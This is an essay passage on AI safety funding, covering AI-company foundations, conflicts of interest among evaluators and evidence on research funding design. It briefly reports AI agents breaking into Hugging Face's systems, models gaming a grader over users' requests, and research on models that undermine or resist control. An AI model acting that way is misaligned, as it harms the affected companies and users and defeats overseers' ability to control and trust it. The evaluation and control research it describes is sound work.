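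The fund may do little for independent AI safety research. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the fund will be a limited company wholly owned by Anthropic, free to give to charities or directly to groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. It intends to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company, and names AI's effect on jobs as one possible use of the fund.

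Employees are more likely to support outside safety groups, because many have ties to effective altruism. Anthropic once matched early employees' donations three to one, and about half the staff take part in donation matching. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how they will divide their giving between AI safety, global health and animal welfare.

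| Source | Held or promised | Approved | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | holds $167 billion, promises $25 billion | $1 billion in eight months of 2026 | $41 million in 2025, several hundred million in 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion | none known | none known |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their equity, about $112 billion | individual decisions | no total known |

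The promises add up to $212 billion, nearly 400 times what the eleven funders gave to AI safety in 2025. If 5 per cent of that money went to AI safety over ten years, the field would get about $1 billion a year, as much as the estimate for Coefficient in 2026. The total would halve if the share prices halved. Inside Philanthropy reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public but has left the timing open.

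Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving of all kinds, and others have estimated similar amounts from company valuations and stated intentions to give. He thinks Coefficient might grow a lot, but doesn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". He will probably be right if the new donors decide for themselves what to fund, but if most of them ask Coefficient for advice, the field could still follow one organisation's judgement even with hundreds of donors.

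### Who pays the evaluators

The new money creates a problem that had no close parallel in wheat or family planning. Some grantees mainly test AI companies' models and tell the public what is wrong with them, while their donors increasingly own shares in those companies.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might resist, is one such group. It was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and that the next wave of such money depends on how much AI companies are worth. She argues that scrutiny of the companies is starting to rise and fall with their share prices.

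A hypothetical example shows how strong this link is. An evaluator has a budget of $10 million, of which $6 million comes from donors who hold half their wealth in one AI company. It publishes a damning report on the company, whose shares fall by 10 per cent. The donors are then 5 per cent poorer, and if they cut their gifts in proportion, the evaluator loses $300,000, or 3 per cent of its budget. That loss is too small to deter it from publishing. But if AI shares fell by 80 per cent across the market, the evaluator would lose $2.4 million, and the other donors it might turn to would be poorer too.

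A bigger worry is that a donor who dislikes a report can decline to renew a grant. Money need not be the motive, since criticism of a company may also be criticism of the donor's friends. The links between funders and companies are unusually close. Politico reported that in 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who handled Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic a few months after Open Philanthropy made grants to RAND.

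Staff have kept moving since then. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leading the team that worked out Open Philanthropy's beliefs about AI, then leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. Jacob Trefethen, who ran a global health programme at Open Philanthropy, now works on the OpenAI Foundation's science grants. All four technical advisers who judged MIRI's research in 2016 have since taken roles connected to Anthropic or OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that is now assessing OpenAI.

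None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding. The field had very few experts ten years ago, so it is unsurprising that they now hold senior positions in several places. But people who trust one another may agree too easily about which worries are serious, as studies of the field's culture had already suggested.

Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to address their financial conflict of interest. In 2023 Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his early investment in Anthropic back into philanthropy. A spokesperson has since told the New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. Levine had earlier called the idea that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees "misguided", and the transfer supports his view. But part of the conflict remains, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares can give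 away more if Anthropic does well. The couple haven't named the non-profit, so outsiders cannot check who controls it or where its grants go.

Moskovitz also said that he had invested to promote safety, the same purpose as his grants. On this view, an Anthropic shareholder who worries about catastrophe has every reason to fund honest evaluators, because an accident would destroy both the company and what he cares about. The argument works for catastrophic risks but is much weaker for the smaller failings that evaluators find more often, such as a misleading safety report, where silence would benefit the company but not the public.

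### Access and safeguards

Evaluators also depend on the company for access to its unreleased models and staff. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four choices credible but agreed that the arrangement fell short of the pledge. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has also taken investment from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, so a conflict of interest could make an evaluator too harsh as well as too lenient.

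The agreements do contain some safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has rules for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. Transluce's six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests will produce findings for both the public and the company, and Transluce has its own independence policy. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine attempts to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential Apollo's freedom to explain publicly what OpenAI did and did not let it examine. Readers can then discount a reassuring report if the evaluators saw very little.

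Apollo and OpenAI had already published uncomfortable results together. In one study, models increasingly favoured what a grader wanted over what users asked for as training went on. OpenAI would not have put its name to that if it allowed only flattering research. But such studies concern general tendencies of training, and a verdict on whether a particular product is safe to sell would be a harder test of OpenAI's tolerance for unwelcome findings.

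In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* borrowed ideas from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Evaluators would check a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on whether they hold. This leaves evaluators less room to favour the developer by choosing easy questions, but it does not settle who should pay for the evaluations.

The OpenAI Foundation could soon make that question harder. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate the safety of AI models, and his programme has money to build them. An institution that took a large grant from it would be testing OpenAI's products with money controlled by a board that largely overlaps with OpenAI's own. Companies also pay their own auditors, but auditors are subject to professional rules and legal liability that AI evaluators don't yet face. When OpenAI offered $2 million for research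 on AI harms in 2025, some critics called it "grantwashing", arguing that small grants entangle researchers while leaving the largest risks unexamined.

### Money from elsewhere

In October 2025 ten American foundations without such ties, including Ford and MacArthur, formed a coalition called Humanity AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reports that they will spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages their pooled fund. Critics accused Open Philanthropy of neglecting these present-day concerns, so the coalition does more to answer that complaint than to offset Coefficient's weight in AI safety itself. Adding its $100 million a year to the 2026 table as a single funder would raise the effective number of funders only from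 2.65 to 2.9.

Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million in 27 grants in 2025, mostly to academics, and expects to double that. The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures have offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, according to the foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Both sums are useful to small research groups but are far smaller than Coefficient's published grants in 2025, which totalled more than $365 million.

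Among the older donors, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund differs most in what it supports. It made 89 grants in 2025, and Tallinn's priorities include legal limits on AI development, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. He was also among Anthropic's largest early investors. He chooses what to fund independently of Moskovitz, but part of his fortune has depended on the same company.

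Governments have the best claim to financial independence, but Britain's AI Security Institute still has links to philanthropists and an AI company. The institute tests leading models before release, and in 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners including Schmidt Sciences and the AI company Anthropic. It has also drawn on work that philanthropists paid for. Coefficient Giving says that Redwood's research on controlling uncooperative AI has spread to the institute. Volunteers organised by an Open Philanthropy grantee have helped to build the institute's tests.

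State support is also uncertain. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports that political support for maintaining the British institute has weakened. The charity has started funding shared testing tools itself, including $63,000 for a public dashboard that lets officials compare evaluation results.

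## What has been measured, and which remedies have support

Nobody can observe how Indian wheat research or American demography would have developed with different donors. Economists have come closer to a fair comparison by studying scientists or fields that were alike until chance gave one of them more money or removed its leader. Most of this work covers American biomedical research, whose main funder is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so it applies to foundations only by analogy.

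### The price of a change of topic

The NIH lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues calls on narrow topics such as children's brain tumours, setting aside $2 million to $3 million for each. The Harvard economist Kyle Myers used these calls to test whether money changes what scientists study. Winners and losers usually differ before the grant arrives, so he had to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant. Myers explains in an appendix to his paper that NIH panels organised by scientific subject score the proposals, which then compete for the budgets of separate institutes, each covering a group of diseases. One of two equally good proposals can therefore be rejected because its institute had less to spend that year.

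Myers (2019) reports in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that applicants who won funding published more than comparable applicants who didn't, and that their work moved closer to the topic of the funding call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

He also found that scientists whose earlier papers resembled a call were far more likely to apply. He used the trade-off between similarity and money to estimate how much it costs to get a scientist to change topics. A scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change 30 per cent of what she studies, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. A draft abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a shift he considered small would take an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funds. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds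 that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

A foundation that offers established professors $200,000 to take up a new subject should therefore expect most applicants to be people who already work on it. This supports the suspicion that funders often find researchers who agree with them more than they change researchers' minds. But the scientists in Myers's data had laboratories and could apply for other NIH grants if a call didn't suit them. The students whom Ford sent to study demography, and the doctoral fellows whom Open Philanthropy supported, had not yet specialised, so they had little to give up. Where a foundation is the only source of money for a subject, a researcher who declines its terms may have to leave the subject. If Myers's estimates hold outside biomedicine, a foundation should have the most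 influence on who enters a field and the least on the senior people already in it.

Steering research need not waste money. Myers (2020) estimates in *The Elasticity of Science* that the extra cost of themed calls may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them.

Larger grants don't necessarily lead to more exploration either. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports that researchers put larger grants into expanding existing projects and were more likely to use smaller ones to try new directions. One possible reason is that a new project needs things money can't buy quickly, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. The Dutch prize winners whom Franssen and colleagues studied did change course, but their large awards came without a set plan, so the conditions on a grant may matter more than its size.

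### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when its most eminent scientist dies. From a list of 12,935 elite American life scientists, they took the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They identified the small subfields each had worked in using the wording and subject labels of papers rather than citations, and compared these with matched subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

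After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, and within five years the newcomers had made up for the collaborators' decline. The newcomers came mainly from other fields, and the extra papers rarely cited the dead scientist. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

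Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their power over grants and journals to keep rivals out. They think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous person in her own field. After a star's death, though, fewer newcomers arrived in fields where her close collaborators held positions that controlled grants or publication.

If most outsiders never apply, a funder's list of rejected proposals will look fair even when the field excludes dissenting approaches. Concentrated money and concentrated judgement also seem to be separate problems. The NIH was the dominant funder of these subfields before and after each star's death, yet its awards to outsiders rose by about 12 per cent afterwards. Because it spreads its decisions over many panels of scientists, it could support a new group fairly quickly. A foundation whose two programme officers take advice from the field's best-known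 figures concentrates both money and judgement.

The comparison doesn't hold when a funder leaves, because the money leaves too. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results even to pure mathematics or particle physics, where people collaborate differently. The results also don't show that science as a whole gained, since the newcomers presumably did less work in their previous fields.

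### Many funders can make the same choices

The largest body of research on concentrated funding is on a different question, whether to give a few scientists a lot of money or many scientists a little. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and reviewed 92. Only 24 had data on how grant size affects results. Most of those found that each extra dollar yielded the same or less beyond a threshold that varied by field and country. The main arguments for large grants are that they pay for expensive equipment, keep teams stable and help recruit good people.

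More than half of the 92 papers dealt with the United States or Canada, and nearly half with medicine. The reviewers wrote in Research Professional News that the results "are not clear-cut". The review helps a dominant funder decide how to divide its money, but even clear results wouldn't establish whether the field needs more funders, because money can be spread widely or concentrated on a few researchers whether it comes from one foundation or a thousand donors.

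Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that grants from public and private funders went mostly to a small elite of researchers and a narrow set of topics. They suggest that the funders had overlapping priorities, used similar standards of excellence and didn't coordinate. CGIAR's many new donors made similar choices at first. A low concentration index for funders is therefore weak evidence that the research they fund is varied.

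Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that a better allocation of existing research budgets would raise scientific output as much as increasing those budgets by about 40 per cent. But they also find it hard to predict which researchers have too little funding and which have too much. No funder has this information, though one that did could allocate money better than any large group of donors.

### One large funder or several

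In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors considered whether Coefficient Giving should double in size or a second organisation of the same size should exist, and preferred the second. Like Emerson, he thinks the test should be whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder if it withdrew, rather than how many funders there are. He thinks nobody could replace Coefficient for many of its grantees.

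He had sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, so the funder was influencing decisions it had never heard about. One programme officer's blind spot can close an organisation if there is no officer at another funder who might disagree. An organisation that assesses $100 million grants is also badly suited to assessing $100,000 ones, which need quick decisions and a tolerance for failure. His most practical argument is that much of the new AI wealth would sit unspent if it depended on the existing funders. Coefficient gave more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, and GiveWell, the charity evaluator, directed $418 million. He doubts that either can more than double in a year, which would limit them to about $2.8 billion together, while he expects AI wealth to bring $37 billion or more into philanthropy.

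He would gain if donors took his advice. He runs a firm that advises major donors and manages a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year, and he says the fund could do far more with $50 million to $100 million. He disclosed this and told readers to discount his argument accordingly. He also listed the main drawbacks. New foundations would poach the few experienced grantmakers, choose grants less well at first, and sometimes pay for the same thing twice.

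His argument combines two benefits that don't always go together. One is protection if a funder collapses, which FTX's grantees lacked in 2022. A second funder provides this only if its wealth doesn't fall at the same time as the first's, and foundations built on Anthropic and OpenAI shares would probably lose value together. The other benefit is variety of judgement, and the Danish study suggests that having more funders doesn't guarantee it. His proposal to hire from outside effective altruism, for instance among the 260,000 or so aid workers who recently lost their jobs, would do more for variety than another foundation staffed from the same circle.

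### The most optimistic funder

The best-known objection to having many independent funders comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done so and hadn't. The argument assumes only that people make independent mistakes, not that anyone is selfish or biased.

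If each of $N$ funders has a probability $p$ of wrongly backing a harmful project, the probability that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of backing the project ($p = 0.1$), the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five funders and 79 per cent with fifteen. The adviser expects fewer than fifteen large new funders, but that is still enough for the problem to be serious. If the project needed support from three out of five funders, the risk would fall below 1 per cent.

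Funders also turn down good projects, so it helps to have several. If five funders judge independently and each wrongly rejects a good project with probability 0.4, all five reject it only about 1 per cent of the time ($0.4^5$). Requiring a majority to approve removes most of that advantage. The table compares four rules, first for funders who judge independently, and then for funders who all follow the same adviser half the time. The adviser makes mistakes as often as each funder does.

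| Support needed | Harmful project funded, independent | Good project funded, independent | Harmful project funded, half shared | Good project funded, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 99% | 25% | 79% |
| Any two of five | 8% | 91% | 9% | 76% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 68% | 5% | 64% |

Shared training and information weaken both results. Five funders who read the same forums are less likely than five independent funders to fund a dangerous project by accident, but also less likely to fund a good one that others have rejected. A majority vote also protects them less, since all five may make the same mistake. If they always followed the same adviser, they would act as a single funder, and every row would show 10 and 60 per cent.

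The table also shows when having five independent funders is worth the risk. Suppose nine of every ten proposals are good and one is harmful. For every ten proposals, five independent funders would support about 3.5 more good projects than a single funder would, and 0.31 more harmful ones. Five funders are therefore better than one unless a harmful project does more than about 11 times as much damage as a good one does good. The ratio is far lower than that for a paper that wastes readers' time, but it could be far higher for a grant that speeds up a dangerous technology. This assumes that each funder can afford everything it likes, which exaggerates both the danger and the benefit of having five.

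The chance of a mistake also depends on how bad the project is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent's estimate equals the project's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A project with a true value of −1 looks worthwhile to at least one of five agents 58 per cent of the time, but a project with a true value of −3 does so less than 1 per cent of the time. Several funders will therefore let through many mildly harmful projects but very few disastrous ones, as long as their errors are small compared with the harm.

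That condition is least likely to hold where harm is rare and nobody has data on it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that society usually has later checks, such as the long trials between a promising molecule and a drug, so an early enthusiast does little damage. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. But much of what AI safety funders pay for, including fellowships, theory and most interpretability research, can do only limited harm. The argument applies more strongly to campaigns that might provoke a backlash, money for AI companies, and work that could reveal how to misuse a model.

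Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice, since many important advances came from people whose contemporaries would have stopped them. They add that we may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that punishment, loyalty and difficulty already hold back people who act alone, so another reason to conform would slow progress. Its example is Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands.

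The adviser's reply that the original paper never recommends a single decision-maker is not quite right. One of the paper's rules lets only the tallest person able to act decide, and in the model this works almost as well as much more complicated strategies. The paper rejects the rule in practice because it gives no protection against that person's own errors, and one dominant funder poses the same problem. The paper instead recommends sharing information, majority votes and a higher threshold for anyone acting alone. In the model, the best threshold is zero when only one agent can act, 0.54 for each of two agents and 1 for each of four, on a scale where 1 is the typical error.

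Funders could combine these ideas by judging ordinary grants separately and consulting each other about the few that might do serious harm. They can share facts about a risk and still judge mostly independently, but sharing provisional verdicts on every applicant would make their opinions depend much more on one another.

### Longer and freer money

The best support for core funding and endowments is indirect. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, surveys research on how funders choose, and considers a 2011 study by Azoulay and others the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work. The scheme they examined tolerated failure over a long period. However, *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reports that papers from competitive grants appear more novel than those from block funding, the core money that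 governments give to institutions. But it also cites studies in which competition disadvantaged high-risk research. Freedom seems to help strong researchers who already want to change direction, but it doesn't make an institute with secure funding take more risks.

An endowment costs much more at the start than renewable grants do. An institute that spends 4 per cent of its capital a year needs $125 million to have an income of $5 million. Coefficient's estimated AI safety giving in 2025 would have endowed three such institutes and left almost nothing for anyone else. No study shows how much better an endowed safety institute would do than one on renewable grants. The case for endowment rests on McCalla's crop centres and the university demography departments, where secure money mattered most after the founder had gone.

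### Making a second funder necessary

A cap on one funder's share of a grantee's budget works like the two-of-five rule in the table. If no funder may supply more than half, a project can't reach its full size until a second funder agrees. With five independent funders, a harmful project is slightly less likely to be funded than with a single funder, and a good project is much more likely to be. With only two funders in the field, both must agree, so a good project gets full funding only 36 per cent of the time ($0.6^2$). Caps therefore make sense once a field has several independent funders, but before then they could leave good projects short of money. No one seems to have measured their effect.

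Matching funds give donors a reason to become that second funder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* reports that $135 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for nine regional research hubs drew more than $2 billion in matching commitments, about 15 times as much. The Federation supports the programme, and the $2 billion is promised money, some of which companies and states might have committed anyway. Matching also sends more money to what donors already favour, as the World Bank's did among the crop centres. Limiting the match to work that has only one funder would avoid this.

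### Letting one person say yes

Regranting lets many people choose which work to fund, though the money stays concentrated. It is fast and can reach people whom a large foundation has never heard of, but regranters may favour their friends and have little time to check for harm. The largest trial of regranting in AI safety, run by the FTX Future Fund, ended within nine months of the fund's launch, before anyone could judge its results.

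Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more formal version, the S-process. Several recommenders study the same applications, and each estimates how much good successive dollars would do at each organisation. A computer program then divides the money among the recommenders and allocates it in small steps, sending each recommender's next portion to the organisation where that recommender estimates it would do the most good. The donor reviews the result and makes the final decision. A project can get money even if only one recommender rates it highly, which averaging the scores would often prevent. The process takes many hours of expert time, and no published study seems to compare its grants with those of an ordinary programme officer.

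Wang tested the idea behind "golden tickets", which let one reviewer save a proposal that the rest of a panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used them since 2017, and the NSF has proposed trials. In one set of Swiss applications, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had a score above the cut-off from at least one reviewer, so reviewers would have many proposals to use such tickets on.

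Wang compared rules for picking the most successful papers from 10,625 that a leading machine learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. For each year, each rule was limited to a number of papers equal to 10 per cent of those accepted. Papers with the highest average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers picked because they had one unusually keen supporter. The papers with one keen supporter did about as well as papers picked by lottery.

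This is the best direct evidence on any of these remedies, and it counts against relying on one enthusiastic reviewer. But a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully than she gives high scores, and Wang could check citations for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers. Citations are also a poor test of dissenting work, because few people work on an unpopular approach and so few will cite it, even if it turns out to be right. MIRI's mathematics would have had too few citations to pass this test in 2016, whatever its merits.

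### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and chance decides among the rest. Supporters argue that panels can't reliably rank the middle of the list. Wang reports that Graves and colleagues reanalysed scores from 2,705 Australian applications to see how much the choice of reviewers mattered. Of the 620 that had won, 59 per cent would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. Only 9 per cent of all the applications would have won every time. A temporary increase in American funding paid for 165 heart and lung research grants that had fallen below the usual cutoff. Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference in citations per dollar between these grants and 458 above the cutoff.

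New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery in one scheme, and its applicants favour random selection by about two to one. A lottery saves reviewers from arguing over tiny differences, but applicants still have to write proposals. Including proposals too far down the ranking also wastes the information in reviewers' scores, since Wang found that average scores beat a lottery even among rejected papers. For a dominant foundation, the main attraction is that programme officers' tastes don't decide close calls. Screening before the draw has to exclude dangerous projects, because a lottery could select them.

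### Governments, critics and outsiders

State money has the best record of keeping a field alive after its founding donors leave. The NIH took over most of the cost of American demography, and the Indian government kept its agricultural institutes running. But a government can stop funding a field as suddenly as a donor can. Ginexi (2026) told the US Congress in *Ginexi Written Testimony* that the NIH had terminated or suspended at least 5,468 grants by April 2026. More than $450 million was still missing after courts had ordered the NIH to restore grants, and 383 clinical trials had lost funding. She was criticising the administration's policy, but even a fraction of these losses would mean that public money offers less security than it seemed to when Ford's population centres turned to it. A field is safer with both foundation and government funding than with either alone, provided they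 don't both stop at once.

Setting money aside for critics is cheap. The Good Science Project reports that Congress gave the NIH $10 million to repeat important experiments and look for fraud. The House of Representatives had suggested $50 million, which would still have been only around a tenth of one per cent of the agency's budget. Choosing the critics is harder. Before the Cairo conference, Ford funded critics its officers already agreed with, so a reserved fund would probably need somebody other than the main funder to spend it. Its results are also hard to measure, because a successful critic may only prevent spending on work that would have failed.

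The last remedy is to put outsiders on grant panels. In 2025 the former head of a Washington advocacy group that had depended on AI safety donors looked up the staff of five of the largest donors and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. He complained that the funders scored most policy proposals without written criteria, so applicants couldn't know what would count as success and nobody could check whether the money followed the funder's stated aims. He had a grievance, but he relied on public biographies, and several funders who read his draft corrected details without changing his main point. He proposed that funders publish a scoring sheet, which they could overrule if they wrote down why.

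Reviewers from outside a field may not be kinder to unusual work. Wang cites research by Boudreau and colleagues in which evaluators gave lower marks to proposals further from their own expertise. Other researchers found that discussion did not make panels agree more reliably, and that adding reviewers beyond the fourth made little difference to how well scores predicted a funding board's decision. These findings suggest using about four reviewers, at least one from outside the field's social circle, who write down their scores before they talk. This would take a few days of expert time for each large grant. The foundation could then publish how often its officers overruled the panel, which would give the public some of the evidence on rejected work that has been missing in all three fields.
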